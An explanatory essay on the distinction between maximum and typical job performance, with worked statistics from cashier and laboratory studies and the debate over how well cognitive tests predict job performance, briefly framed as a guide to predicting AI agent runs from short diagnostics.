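# Maximum versus typical performance, and what short cognitive tests predict about sustained work by people and AI agents

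## What are maximum performance, typical performance and predictive validity?

A supermarket can measure a cashier's speed in two ways. A supervisor can stand beside the till, ask the cashier to go as fast as possible, and count the items scanned in a few minutes. Or the store can leave the cashier alone and take the average speed from the till's records for the month. Industrial psychologists call the speed in the timed trial the cashier's maximum performance and the monthly average the cashier's typical performance. The two can rank the same staff quite differently, because a cashier who is fast in the trial may coast through ordinary shifts while a slower colleague keeps up a steady pace.

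Employers run into this difference whenever they hire. They see applicants on their best behaviour for an hour or two, then pay for their ordinary work for years. Since early in the twentieth century, psychologists have offered employers short tests of reasoning, knowledge or skill, and have checked the tests' predictive validity, which is how well the scores predict success in the job.

### From tests to jobs

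Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist who wrote a standard textbook on testing, distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance in 1949 and again in 1960. According to Klehe and Latham (2008) in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Cronbach's tests of maximum performance show how well people can do at their best, so the examiner encourages everyone to earn the highest score they can. These include tests of cognitive ability and tests of a particular skill or body of knowledge. Tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Cronbach gave the example of a suitable employee, who stays courteous in her daily work when she is no longer on her best behaviour.

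Typical performance is usually measured with questionnaires in which people describe what they commonly do. These self-reports are only indirect evidence of behavior, and job applicants have good reason to overstate their diligence.

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli carried Cronbach's division over from tests to the work itself. They set a timed job sample against four weeks of ordinary work by supermarket cashiers, and found only a weak relation between the two. They also named three conditions that make a performance a maximum one:

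1. The worker knows that someone is evaluating the performance.
2. The worker has an instruction, explicit or implicit, to do their best, and accepts it.
3. The evaluation is short enough for the worker to stay focused throughout.

Typical performance is measured under the opposite conditions. Workers are more or less unaware that anyone might be evaluating them, nobody has told them to do their best, and their performance is averaged over a long period. *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010), a thesis on sushi chefs, gives an academic parallel. Business school applicants' scores on the GMAT, an admission test, indicate the best they could do as students, while their grade average over the whole degree reflects what they actually did.

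Sackett later described maximum performance as the level a person can produce on demand, which is different from a personal record. In his basketball example, if he can sink seven free throws out of ten when he concentrates, a lucky run of ten does not become his maximum. Some researchers have nonetheless used the highest value in a worker's everyday record as the maximum, which Klehe and Latham list among the weaknesses of the field. That value depends a good deal on luck, and it may come from a day when none of the three conditions held.

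In 1993, Cathy DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed a rival definition, in which maximum performance is the level people reach when the job's demands peak. Xu gives the example of a Canadian accountant between February and April, when tax returns fall due. An accounting firm may well care more about those months than about the rest of the year. But by the 1988 conditions, work in tax season is closer to typical performance under a heavy load, because the season is far too long for unbroken concentration and nobody is timing the accountant for most of it.

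Sackett and his colleagues treated maximum and typical performance as the two ends of a continuum, and later studies have measured them over very different lengths of time. Klehe and Latham had MBA students rate one another's teamwork, and used ratings from a five-day period as the measure of maximum performance. In a laboratory experiment, Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had students look up product prices online for an hour and a half, and took both the maximum and the typical measures from that one session. The "maximum" period in the first study was therefore many times longer than the "typical" period in the second. Klehe and Latham chose a longer maximum period deliberately, because a few minutes of teamwork leave out tasks such as preparing for a meeting and give raters very little to judge, but this weakened the contrast between the two conditions. Calling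 a measure "maximum" therefore means only that it is closer to that end of the continuum than the measure it is compared with.

### Predictors, criteria and correlations

Checking a forecast requires measuring both a predictor and a criterion. The predictor is the test or other measure used to make the forecast, and the criterion is the outcome being forecast. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) gives performance appraisals and peer reviews as examples of criteria, and describes two ways to establish a statistical link between predictor and criterion. In a predictive study, researchers test people first and collect the criterion later. In a concurrent study, they collect both at about the same time, usually from people already in the job. A concurrent study is quicker, but it leaves out people the employer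 turned away and those who have since quit.

Measures of job performance, the criteria that tests are meant to predict, are hard to check. A supervisor's rating depends on the supervisor, and a sales figure depends on the sales territory. As Gottfredson (1991) explains in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, there is no ultimate standard to compare either with. For decades psychologists refined their predictors and used whatever criterion was available. When the American armed forces tried in the 1980s to link their enlistment tests to job performance, they developed at least sixteen kinds of criterion measure for technical proficiency, which was supposed to be a single thing. Gottfredson thinks even measures built to capture the same thing will usually capture somewhat different things, so choosing a criterion means deciding which kind of performance the organization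 values.

Developers of AI systems now face the same kind of forecasting problem. An agent run is one attempt by an AI system to complete a task through many successive actions with tools, such as searching files, editing code and running programs. Long runs take time and money, and a failure near the end can waste all the earlier work, so developers would like to predict how a run will go by using a diagnostic, which is a brief, scored test of the model. The diagnostic would be the predictor, and the success of the run would be the criterion.

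Psychologists usually measure how well a predictor works by correlating its scores with the criterion, and they call the result a validity coefficient. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, every increase in one goes with a proportionate increase in the other. At 0, the two have no straight-line relation. A negative correlation means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

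Take five invented cashiers. Their speeds are in items per minute, and they average 24 in a timed trial and 17 over the month.

| Cashier | Timed trial | Month | Trial minus average | Month minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 22 | 15 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 24 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 26 | 16 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| E | 28 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The products in the last column add up to 6. The squared deviations add up to 40 for the trial and 10 for the month. The correlation is 6 divided by the square root of 40 × 10, which is 6/20, or 0.30.

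A correlation of 0.30 leaves plenty of room for surprises. Cashier C was only average in the trial and turned out the fastest over the month. The best straight-line forecast from these figures adds 0.15 items per minute to the monthly speed for each extra item per minute in the trial, so cashier E, the star of the trial, gets a forecast of 17.6, barely above the average of 17. (Five people are far too few for a real study, where chance alone could easily produce a figure of this size.)

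The correlation also doesn't reflect the fact that every cashier slowed down. If each cashier had worked exactly 7 items per minute slower over the month than in the trial, the correlation would have been 1. A validity coefficient measures whether the people who do well on the predictor are the ones who do well on the criterion, not how far performance drops between the two. Someone who needs to know how well a person will do, rather than who will do better, has to look at the levels of performance as well.

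Measurement error in either the test or the criterion pulls the correlation between them towards zero. Gottfredson defines reliability as the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people instead of from error. If a supervisor timed the same five cashiers on Monday and again on Wednesday and got a different order, much of what the stopwatch recorded would be noise. *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) cites research in which the results of mutual fund managers had no reliability at all from one year to the next. No test could predict a criterion like that. When reliability is merely low, researchers often correct the correlation upwards, though they disagree about how much. Gottfredson adds that a noisy criterion can still be used to pick the best test, because with enough people in the study, the tests that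 predict it best will also best predict a cleaner measure of the same thing.

A measure can also be reliable but wrong. *A Confirmatory Test of a Model of Performance Determinants* (McCloy, Campbell and Cudeck, 1994) divides the variation in any performance measure into a relevant part, random error, and contamination, which is consistent across measurements but irrelevant. For example, a cashier who always gets the till with the new scanner will have good figures every month, partly because of the scanner.

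The most common predictor in this research is general mental ability, also called general cognitive ability, which is what different cognitive tests measure in common. People who do well on vocabulary questions also tend to do well on arithmetic and shape puzzles, and psychologists estimate general mental ability from that overlap.

### Why ability should count for more at the maximum end

The theory behind the distinction rests on an account of performance by John Campbell, an organizational psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Campbell defines performance as actions that serve the organization's goals. He separates it from results such as sales, which also depend on things outside a worker's control, and identifies three direct determinants of performance.

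Declarative knowledge is knowledge of the relevant facts, such as the till code for loose aubergines. Procedural knowledge and skill come from combining those facts with practice, until the cashier can key in the code without looking. Motivation is the combined effect of three choices: whether to put effort into the task (direction), how much effort to put in (level), and how long to keep it up (persistence). McCloy and colleagues argue that performance has "3, and only 3" determinants. Campbell and Wiernik write that everything else that seems to matter at work, from personality to pay to a good boss, has its effect through these three. This includes general mental ability. Bright people tend to perform well because they pick up the knowledge and skills of the job, so a cognitive test measures something that affects performance indirectly.

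DuBois and her colleagues matched the conditions for maximum performance to Campbell's three choices about effort. Workers who know they are being watched can hardly direct their effort elsewhere without risking discipline. If they accept the instruction to do their best, their level of effort is high. Persistence matters little over a few minutes, because almost anyone can concentrate for that long. Over an ordinary month, workers are free to make all three choices.

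Ability should therefore correlate more strongly with maximum than with typical performance, but only if observation narrows the differences in motivation, so that people who normally make less effort catch up with the rest. Suppose that performance is ability plus motivation, that the two are uncorrelated, and that people differ equally in both. The correlation between ability and performance is then 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.71. If observation raised everyone's motivation by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.71, because the differences between people would not change. If observation halved the standard deviation of motivation, the correlation would rise to 0.89, and if it removed the differences in motivation entirely, the correlation would reach 1.

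The assumption that ability and motivation are unrelated is doubtful, because people are more willing to work at things they expect to succeed in. Klehe and Latham found a correlation of 0.44 between ability and motivation among their students. When the same calculation includes that correlation, ability correlates 0.85 with performance if motivation varies freely and 0.94 if its spread is halved, which is about half the difference predicted before. So even if the theory is right, researchers should not expect a large difference, and measurement noise will shrink it further.

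Cognitive tests measure maximum performance, but employers usually want to predict typical performance. Klehe and Latham report that Robert Guion, a specialist in personnel testing, thought this mismatch partly explained why many predictors forecast job performance only modestly, and that Campbell suspected the same.

Campbell nevertheless doubted that motivation explains the whole difference between maximum and typical performance, and others have given reasons to doubt it too. Campbell and Wiernik note an argument that a demand for maximum performance can make people use extra abilities, so that the hurried cashier uses abilities the unhurried one doesn't need. Pressure can also make people worse at complex tasks. Some work, such as leadership, may not improve much when a person tries harder.

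A more direct challenge came from Kirk and Brown, who found in 2003 that workers' confidence in their own ability and their need for achievement were related to their scores on a walk-through performance test. If the test had made everyone equally motivated, these traits should have made little difference. Klehe and Anderson fairly reply that confidence rests partly on people's knowledge of how able they are, so it should correlate with performance anyway. That argument applies less easily to need for achievement. They also point out that one correlation under one condition cannot refute a claim about the difference between two conditions. Settling the question required measuring the same people's effort with and without the pressure of evaluation. In 2007, Klehe and Anderson knew of no earlier study of typical and maximum performance that had tested whether motivation rises under that pressure.

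## How far does performance under observation differ from everyday performance, and why?

Observation can raise people's output, and it can also change how they rank against each other if some respond to it more than others. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli examined the ranking in their 1988 study of supermarket cashiers.

### The supermarket study

The data came from two samples of cashiers at 12 supermarket chains, one of new hires and one of established staff. One sample had 635 people and the other 735. To measure maximum performance, the researchers gave the cashiers a standardized job sample test and recorded their speed and accuracy over several timed periods. To measure typical performance, they recorded the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of entries each cashier voided during four weeks of ordinary work.

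Xu reports correlations between test speed and speed over the four weeks of 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy they were 0.11 and 0.17. In samples of this size even 0.11 is unlikely to be a fluke, so the test did carry some information about daily work, but very little. If test speed and monthly speed both follow a bell curve, a cashier in the faster half on the test has a 54% chance of being in the faster half over the month at a correlation of 0.14, and a 60% chance at 0.32, compared with 50% if the two speeds were unrelated.

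Xu reports that the measures were highly reliable, so noisy measurement, a common cause of low correlations, is unlikely to explain this one. Cashiers who were fast at one point in the test tended to be fast at the next, and their speed on ordinary shifts was also consistent. Many of those who were fast in one setting were not fast in the other.

That does not prove that observation caused the difference. A standardized test is the same for everyone, while ordinary shifts vary. Cashiers scan fewer groceries on quiet mornings because there are fewer customers, and a customer looking for coins slows down even the fastest cashier. If the same staff always work the quiet mornings, the effect of their shifts will look like a stable difference between people, and a high reliability figure won't rule this out.

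Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's 2007 view that a fair comparison requires measuring both kinds of performance reliably, in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time. He thought that field studies generally failed to meet these conditions, and that short laboratory studies could not capture long-term performance. After reading everything published by then, he concluded that little research had directly addressed how closely the two kinds of performance are related. He called this line of work "my biggest disappointment" because so few people had studied a distinction he considered so useful.

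Sackett and his colleagues also compared both measures with supervisors' ratings of the cashiers. According to Klehe and Anderson, the ratings followed the cashiers' maximum speed and accuracy significantly more closely than their typical levels. This makes sense if supervisors prompt maximum performance by coming over to check on someone. Colleagues at neighbouring tills see more of a cashier's typical performance.

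The finding matters beyond supermarkets because psychologists often check a test by how well it predicts supervisors' ratings. If ratings lean towards what people do while the boss is looking, a test that predicts them well may predict everyday work less well, and nobody would notice from the ratings alone.

Colleagues also observe cashiers during everyday work. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) analysed detailed productivity records from a large supermarket chain. Cashiers put in more effort when fast colleagues could see them work. Fast colleagues whom they could see, but who could not see them, had no such effect, so cashiers were not simply taking inspiration from them. The response was stronger towards colleagues who often shared a shift with the cashier, and Mas and Moretti attributed it to social pressure and mutual monitoring.

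This is good evidence that being seen changes effort in a real job. It also means that "typical" performance is less uniform than the name suggests, because a month's average combines more and less observed work, in proportions that depend partly on who is working at the till behind the cashier.

### Across other jobs

*The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012), a meta-analysis that statistically pools many studies, estimates the correlation between the two at 0.42. This figure has been adjusted upward for measurement error, which is one reason it is higher than any of the supermarket figures. Squared, it means that the two kinds of performance share about 18% of their variation. Beus and Whitman call the association moderate and consider the distinction meaningful.

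The 0.42 is an average across studies. The correlation varied significantly with task complexity, the type of performance measure, and the study setting. The average could therefore be well off for any particular job, so an employer deciding how far to trust an observed trial needs a figure for similar work, measured in a similar way.

Beus and Whitman also tested three time-related moderators, and none made a meaningful difference. The 1988 definition counts brevity among the conditions for maximum performance, so one might expect timing to affect how well a short trial agrees with everyday work. But studies that differ in timing tend to differ in their tasks and measures too, so pooling them is a poor way to isolate the effect of timing, which could still matter within a single job.

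In *The relationship between typical and maximum performance across levels of job complexity*, Jordan (1990) measured how much more people get done when someone is watching, which none of these correlations measures. The study used computerized performance records of 69 tele-services representatives. They performed significantly better in the maximum condition, and the improvement did not differ significantly between three levels of job complexity, though a study of 69 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. Beus and Whitman found that complexity did matter, but they were testing the agreement between the two kinds of performance rather than the size of the improvement.

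Klehe and Latham wrote in 2008 that no field study had compared average levels of typical and maximum performance, so they seem not to have known of Jordan's thesis. They knew of three laboratory experiments, and people performed better under maximum conditions in two of them but not the third.

Xu observed 48 sushi chefs at work in Canada under both maximum and typical performance conditions and found a significant gap within individuals. The gap's size was related to the chefs' self-regulation (roughly, how well they manage their own effort), their general tendency towards negative moods, and their time in the job. The link with self-regulation fits the idea that the gap comes from motivation. But if so, conscientiousness should also have mattered, as Xu had expected, and it did not. With only 48 chefs, neither result is strong evidence.

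### Five minutes with an experimenter in the room

Klehe and Anderson tried to vary only whether people were observed. They asked 150 student volunteers to imagine working for a computer-hardware retailer that wanted to know its competitors' prices. The students had to find one product after another in the online catalogues of two real shops and type in the price. The researchers had blocked the quick-search function, so the students had to click through page after page, and many products had almost identical names, such as the Philips Brilliance 170B2T and 170B2Y monitors. Eight students walked out and gave up their reward, six of them complaining of boredom. Another four were lost to technical problems, which left 138.

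The researchers made the task tedious on purpose, because people often start a new job with enthusiasm that fades over weeks or months, and the study needed it to fade within the hour. After ten minutes of supervised practice and some questionnaires, each student worked alone for most of an hour and a half at an ordinary computer with games installed and full internet access. Students could also chat or make phone calls, but software recorded what they did. About 45 minutes in, the experimenter returned and stood watching for five minutes. If a student asked why, the experimenter answered, "just checking how you're doing". The experimenter then left the student alone until the end.

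| Average | First unwatched period | Watched period | Second unwatched period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Search efficiency score | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students found a correct price about every 69 seconds while being watched, compared with every 92 seconds in the first unwatched period and 86 in the second. Their effort, measured in clicks, declined during both unwatched periods, much more steeply in the second. It did not decline during the watched period, but that lasted only five minutes, which is too short for most people to tire.

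The students spent far less time on the task in the second unwatched period than in the first, but their output held up. Dividing average output by the average share of time spent on the task gives a rough rate of 0.93 prices per working minute in the first period, 1.06 under observation and 1.19 in the last. The students worked more slowly under observation than in the last period, but they got more done because they spent more of the time working.

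The search efficiency scores support the same conclusion. Klehe and Anderson scored students highest when they looked up the same product at the other shop or another product of the same kind at the same shop. They scored students lowest when they changed both the shop and the kind of product, such as going from a DVD drive at one shop to a printer at the other. The students searched significantly less efficiently under observation than in the last period. Practice might explain some of that difference, since the last period came later. But practice would also have made their score under observation higher than in the first period, and it was slightly lower, though not significantly.

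Klehe and Anderson suggest that the experimenter's presence may have distracted the students or made them anxious. The students may also have preferred to be seen doing the items in order, but searching efficiently within one kind of product meant skipping a few items on the list.

A weakness of the design is that every student went through the three periods in the same order, and no comparison group worked for the hour and a half without a visit. Time on task fell from 70% before the visit to 59% after it. Boredom is the obvious cause, but students may also have relaxed once the inspection was over. Klehe and Anderson mention research in which people lose interest in a task when they experience evaluation as control. If something similar happened here, part of the difference between the watched period and the last one arose because the visit reduced students' effort afterward.

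### Did the same students come out on top?

Observation changed the students' ranking much less than it seems to have changed the cashiers'. To judge how much the ranking changed, one has to compare the watched period with each unwatched period, and then the unwatched periods with each other.

| Periods compared | Correlation in performance | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| First unwatched and watched | 0.65 | 0.90 |
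| Watched and second unwatched | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| First and second unwatched | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The last column corrects the correlations for the unreliability of the measures. Reliability was 0.75 for the first unwatched period, 0.69 for the watched one and 0.67 for the second unwatched one. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so the first line is 0.65 divided by the square root of 0.75 × 0.69. The corrected correlation between the two unwatched periods is 1.03. A true correlation cannot be higher than 1, but a corrected one can, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. The 1.03 is best read as "about 1", which means the two unwatched periods ranked the students as consistently as the measurements allowed.

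The watched period agreed less well with the first period (0.65) and the last (0.49) than those two unwatched periods agreed with each other (0.73). With 138 people, the difference between 0.73 and 0.65 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.73 and 0.49 is too large for that. The passage of time can't explain it either, because the watched period came between the other two. If the students' order had merely drifted as they got tired or learned the task, the two unwatched periods should have agreed least, not most.

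A corrected figure of 0.72 or 0.90 is still far above those for the cashiers, whose measures were too reliable for a correction to close the gap. This may be partly because the students were always fairly close to maximum conditions. They knew they were being studied, they had met the experimenter, and the experiment lasted only an afternoon. Klehe and Anderson trust the second unwatched period more as a measure of typical performance because the novelty had worn off by then, and performance in that period agreed less closely with performance in the watched one. Cashiers on an ordinary shift have had months or years to get used to the work. They also serve customers, which the students did not, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference is due to observation.

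### Is it a matter of effort?

Under the theory behind the distinction, the watched students should have tried harder, and their results should then have depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in ability. They did try harder, and the correlations moved in the predicted direction.

| Correlation with correct prices per minute | First unwatched period | Watched period | Second unwatched period |
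|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Task-related clicks | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Interest in the task | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge test | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Search efficiency | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The knowledge test had 13 multiple-choice questions about computers and online catalogues. One asked what TCO stands for in the name of a monitor. It is a pollution norm from a Swedish employees' confederation, and students who knew that had one less set of meaningless letters to remember. The students took the test before searching, so their later success could not have affected their scores.

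The theory fits the evidence so far, but it also requires observation to make people more alike in their effort, and the standard deviations in Klehe and Anderson's results do not support this. Time on task had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points in the first unwatched period, 24 under observation and 21 in the last period. For clicks per minute, the standard deviations were 4.2, 4.6 and 4.0. Students worked harder on average when the experimenter was there, but their effort varied about as much as before. If effort simply adds to ability, a rise in average effort without a smaller spread should have left the correlations roughly unchanged.

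The spread in performance did change. The standard deviation of correct prices per minute was 0.33 and 0.37 in the unwatched periods and 0.51 in the watched one. Klehe and Latham had expected maximum conditions to narrow the spread, and in 2008 they wrote that no study had yet examined the question, but in the earlier experiment the spread widened.

We can use these numbers to calculate how many more prices per minute went with each advantage, by multiplying its correlation with performance by the standard deviation of performance and dividing by its own standard deviation. An extra ten percentage points of time on task was associated with 0.08 more prices per minute in the first period, 0.09 under observation and 0.10 in the last, so the benefit changed little. The benefit of extra clicks fell by about a third. An extra ten percentage points on the knowledge test was associated with 0.05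 more prices per minute in each unobserved period and 0.13 more under observation. Time on task correlated less with performance under observation mainly because knowledge made a much bigger difference in that period.

A likely reason is that effort multiplies ability instead of adding to it. A student who understands the catalogues gets more done in each extra minute than one who doesn't, so when everyone works more, the gap between them grows. Ability would then matter more under observation even if people's effort still varied as much as before.

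The idea is an old one in psychology, but it has not held up very well in general. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017), in *Performance = f(Ability × Motivation)?*, conducted a meta-analysis of how ability and motivation combine. Their separate, additive effects accounted for about 91% of the explained variation in job performance, and their interaction for only about 9%. Where there was an interaction, ability did not consistently matter more at higher levels of motivation. The pattern among the price-searching students may therefore be specific to this kind of task, or to these 138 people.

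Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that ability mattered more than motivation on work-related tasks in the laboratory, while the two were similarly important for performance in actual jobs. Laboratory volunteers have agreed to do what a psychologist asks, and most will make some effort. Experiments on students are therefore likely to overstate what ability alone can do.

Klehe and Anderson also tested the motivation explanation more directly. They predicted performance in each unwatched period from the same student's performance under observation, then checked which other measures improved the prediction. If effort alone explains the gap between watched and unwatched performance, only measures of effort should help. For the first unwatched period, time on the task, clicks and persistence improved the prediction, but search efficiency did not. For the second, both time on the task and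 search efficiency improved it. Some students did better or worse on their own than the watched period had suggested partly because they searched differently, which supports Campbell's doubt that motivation explains everything.

Effort also still predicted performance while the experimenter was in the room. Search efficiency was the best predictor of observed performance, but time on the task and knowledge both improved the prediction noticeably, so the short observed trial did not isolate ability. Sackett and his colleagues had hoped to estimate how much ability contributes to everyday performance by comparing it with maximum performance. Klehe and Anderson think that hope may have been too optimistic.

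Kirk and Brown (2003), in *Latent constructs of proximal and distal motivation predicting performance*, had already reached a similar conclusion from their walk-through test of 90 employees. But they measured motivation after the test, so doing well may have made employees more confident.

Klehe and Anderson asked their students how confident they were before the main search began, and their answers still correlated with performance under observation. The correlation for confidence in using computers was 0.31 under observation, compared with 0.45 and 0.44 in the unwatched periods. For confidence in using the internet, it was 0.18, compared with 0.37 and 0.33. Kirk and Brown were therefore right that motivation still matters when people know they are being tested, though it matters less, as the 1988 theory held. The strict version of that theory, in which everyone tries equally hard under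 observation, can be dropped.

Klehe and Latham's study of MBA students gave the strict version more support. Knowledge and skill in teamwork predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance. The researchers measured motivation through interviews about what students had done in past situations and would do in future ones, but only 79 of the 167 students were interviewed. The researchers lost an unknown share of messages to and from students when the e-mail system changed, and about forty scheduled interviews after the attacks of September 11, 2001. With so few people, they could easily have missed a weak effect of motivation on maximum performance. An earlier analysis of the interviews found that they predicted typical performance significantly better than maximum performance, which also suggests that motivation matters less under observation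 but doesn't show that it has no effect.

### Which jobs do the findings apply to?

Most of the 138 students were psychology undergraduates with no particular interest in computer hardware. Klehe and Anderson expect their results to apply mainly to repetitive, detailed work that people find dull. Someone who enjoys the work may try just as hard when unobserved, which would shrink or even reverse the gap. It would be a mistake to apply the 82% and 59% figures to engineers or surgeons, for example.

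Another limitation is that the watched period lasted only five minutes. At 0.87 prices per minute, the average student found four or five prices while the experimenter was there, compared with close to thirty in each unwatched period. The measure was still about as reliable as the others, which is surprising for such a small sample of work. On a task where each attempt takes half an hour, five minutes would produce nothing to score. The researchers inferred from the change in behaviour that the students had felt evaluated during the visit, rather than asking them, which would have spoiled the period that followed.

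The findings are least likely to apply to work that people have not yet mastered. In a separate experiment, Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels found that maximum conditions could make people perform worse on a task they considered difficult or had not sufficiently learned. For example, a trainee might fumble while the instructor watches but do the job properly alone, in the "typical" condition. An employer who takes the observed attempt for the trainee's best will underestimate what the trainee can do.

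## How well do cognitive tests predict job performance?

For more than two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a summary of hiring research that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. A 2023 meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, covers only studies from this century and reports a correlation of 0.22.

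All three are operational validities, meaning researchers corrected the raw correlations for error in the measure of job performance and, where they thought it justified, for range restriction. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the top half on the test has a 67% chance of being in the top half of performers at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31, and 57% at 0.22.

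The 1998 and 2022 figures rest largely on the same old studies, and the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 comes mainly from different corrections. Studies from this century found lower correlations even before correction, so the drop to 0.22 needs a different explanation.

Most of the old evidence comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve tests that American employment offices used to guide unemployed people towards jobs. Hunter analyzed 515 studies of the battery, covering 38,620 people, according to Salgado and Moscoso (2019) in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*. Of those studies, 425 measured job performance and 90 measured success in training. According to Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, the battery accounts for 88% of the studies behind the 0.31 figure.

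### The two corrections

Suppose that workers' test scores correlate 0.25 with their supervisors' ratings. The ratings contain error, because two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. To estimate how well the test would predict a rating free of that error, researchers divide by the square root of the criterion's reliability:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of the criterion)

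Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60 for measures of job performance. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 for this unreliability means dividing it by the square root of 0.60, which gives 0.32. Researchers don't correct for error in the test, because employers have to hire on the actual scores, which contain that error.

The corrected validity depends considerably on the assumed reliability of supervisors' ratings. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, cite meta-analyses that estimate agreement between supervisors at 0.50 to 0.60. Salgado and Moscoso found an average of 0.70 in 39 of the old studies, perhaps because the supervisors rated purely for research and with an analyst's help. An observed validity of 0.25 becomes 0.35 after correction if reliability is 0.50, but only 0.30 if it is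 0.70. Choosing the lower reliability estimate out of caution therefore produces a higher validity estimate.

Counts of output usually need less correction for unreliability. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the supermarket cashiers' speeds had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four weeks. At 0.95, the correction would barely change a correlation of 0.25.

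The second correction deals with range restriction. Researchers can observe job performance only in people who got the job. If a company hires only high scorers, its workers differ little on the test, and differences in effort, experience and luck account for more of the variation in their work. The correlation among the workers is then lower than it would have been had the company hired everyone who applied. Robert Thorndike, an American specialist in testing, set out the standard correction in 1949:

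corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the workers, already corrected for reliability, and U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores. If the workers' standard deviation is 0.67 times the applicants', U is 1 divided by 0.67, or 1.49. The numerator is then 0.48 and the denominator 1.06, so the correlation rises from 0.32 to about 0.45. The correction for reliability comes first because researchers normally measure the agreement between supervisors among people who already have the job.

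The two corrections nearly double the original 0.25. The increase is justified if 0.60 and 0.67 are right, and since 2022 researchers have mostly argued about the 0.67.

Thorndike's formula above assumes that the employer hired on the test alone, which Sackett and colleagues call exceedingly rare. When the employer selected people on something else, researchers often use a method that Hunter, Schmidt and Huy Le published in 2006. Random error in test scores does not shrink when an employer selects people, so the range of the workers' underlying ability must have narrowed more than the range of their scores. The 2006 method accounts for this and can produce much larger corrections.

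### Are current employees so alike?

Hunter did not have applicants' scores, so he used the spread of scores among workers pooled from all the different jobs. This pool includes differences between jobs as well as within them, since bookkeepers as a group may score higher than packers. Its standard deviation was about 50% larger than the average within a single job, which gives the ratio of 0.67. That ratio is right for hiring if the people who apply for bookkeeping jobs are as varied as the entire workforce.

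A panel of the National Academy of Sciences objected in 1989 that test scores might vary less among applicants for a particular job than among applicants for all jobs together. Sackett and Daniel Ostgaard checked in 1994 and found that they were on average about 10% less spread out. Salgado and Moscoso read this as strong support for Hunter's method, since 10% is not much. Sackett now uses the same 10% to argue for a smaller correction.

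The 2022 argument applied to meta-analyses of hiring methods in general, as well as to Hunter's data. Few studies report how restricted their samples were, so meta-analysts usually take the average restriction from those that do and apply it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues point out that the studies with this information are predictive ones, in which researchers tested applicants and could compare them with the people hired. Restriction can be severe in these studies if the employer used the test to choose among the applicants. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of the test being studied. A correction that suits the predictive studies is therefore far too large for most of the data.

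The workers' test scores should be less spread out than the applicants'. The size of the difference depends on how selective the employer was and how closely the test correlates with whatever the employer used to choose among applicants. The table gives the workers' spread as a share of the applicants' spread, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that the employer hires strictly from the top.

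| Correlation between the test and the basis for hiring | Top half hired | Top 30% hired | Top 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 (hired on the test itself) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of test scores among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants. If the employer instead uses an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, the ratio is 0.92. At that correlation, the ratio cannot fall below 0.87, however selective the employer is. Sackett and colleagues say that different kinds of hiring method almost always correlate less than 0.50 with one another, so they considered a ratio of 0.67 implausible for a typical concurrent study.

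They therefore adopted what they call the principle of conservative estimation, under which no correction is better than one that probably overshoots. For cognitive tests, they corrected only for reliability. By their reasoning, the resulting 0.31 is more likely to be a little low than too high.

They report that many practitioners were relieved because they had never been able to match the old figures in their own companies. This is weak evidence. A company's own study also has a restricted sample, so both sides would expect a low figure.

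### The case for a larger correction

Ones and Viswesvaran mainly object that the 2022 paper relies on inference about how restricted the samples should be, when data were available to check. The manual for the test battery gives a standard deviation for every sample, and they say a quick analysis appears to confirm Hunter's values. They also list ways a workforce can become more uniform. Employers dismiss the weakest people during probation and promote the strongest out of the job, and some of the best candidates turn down the offer. Employers also re-examine tests they already use for hiring, and although such a study is concurrent, the employer selected its subjects using the test.

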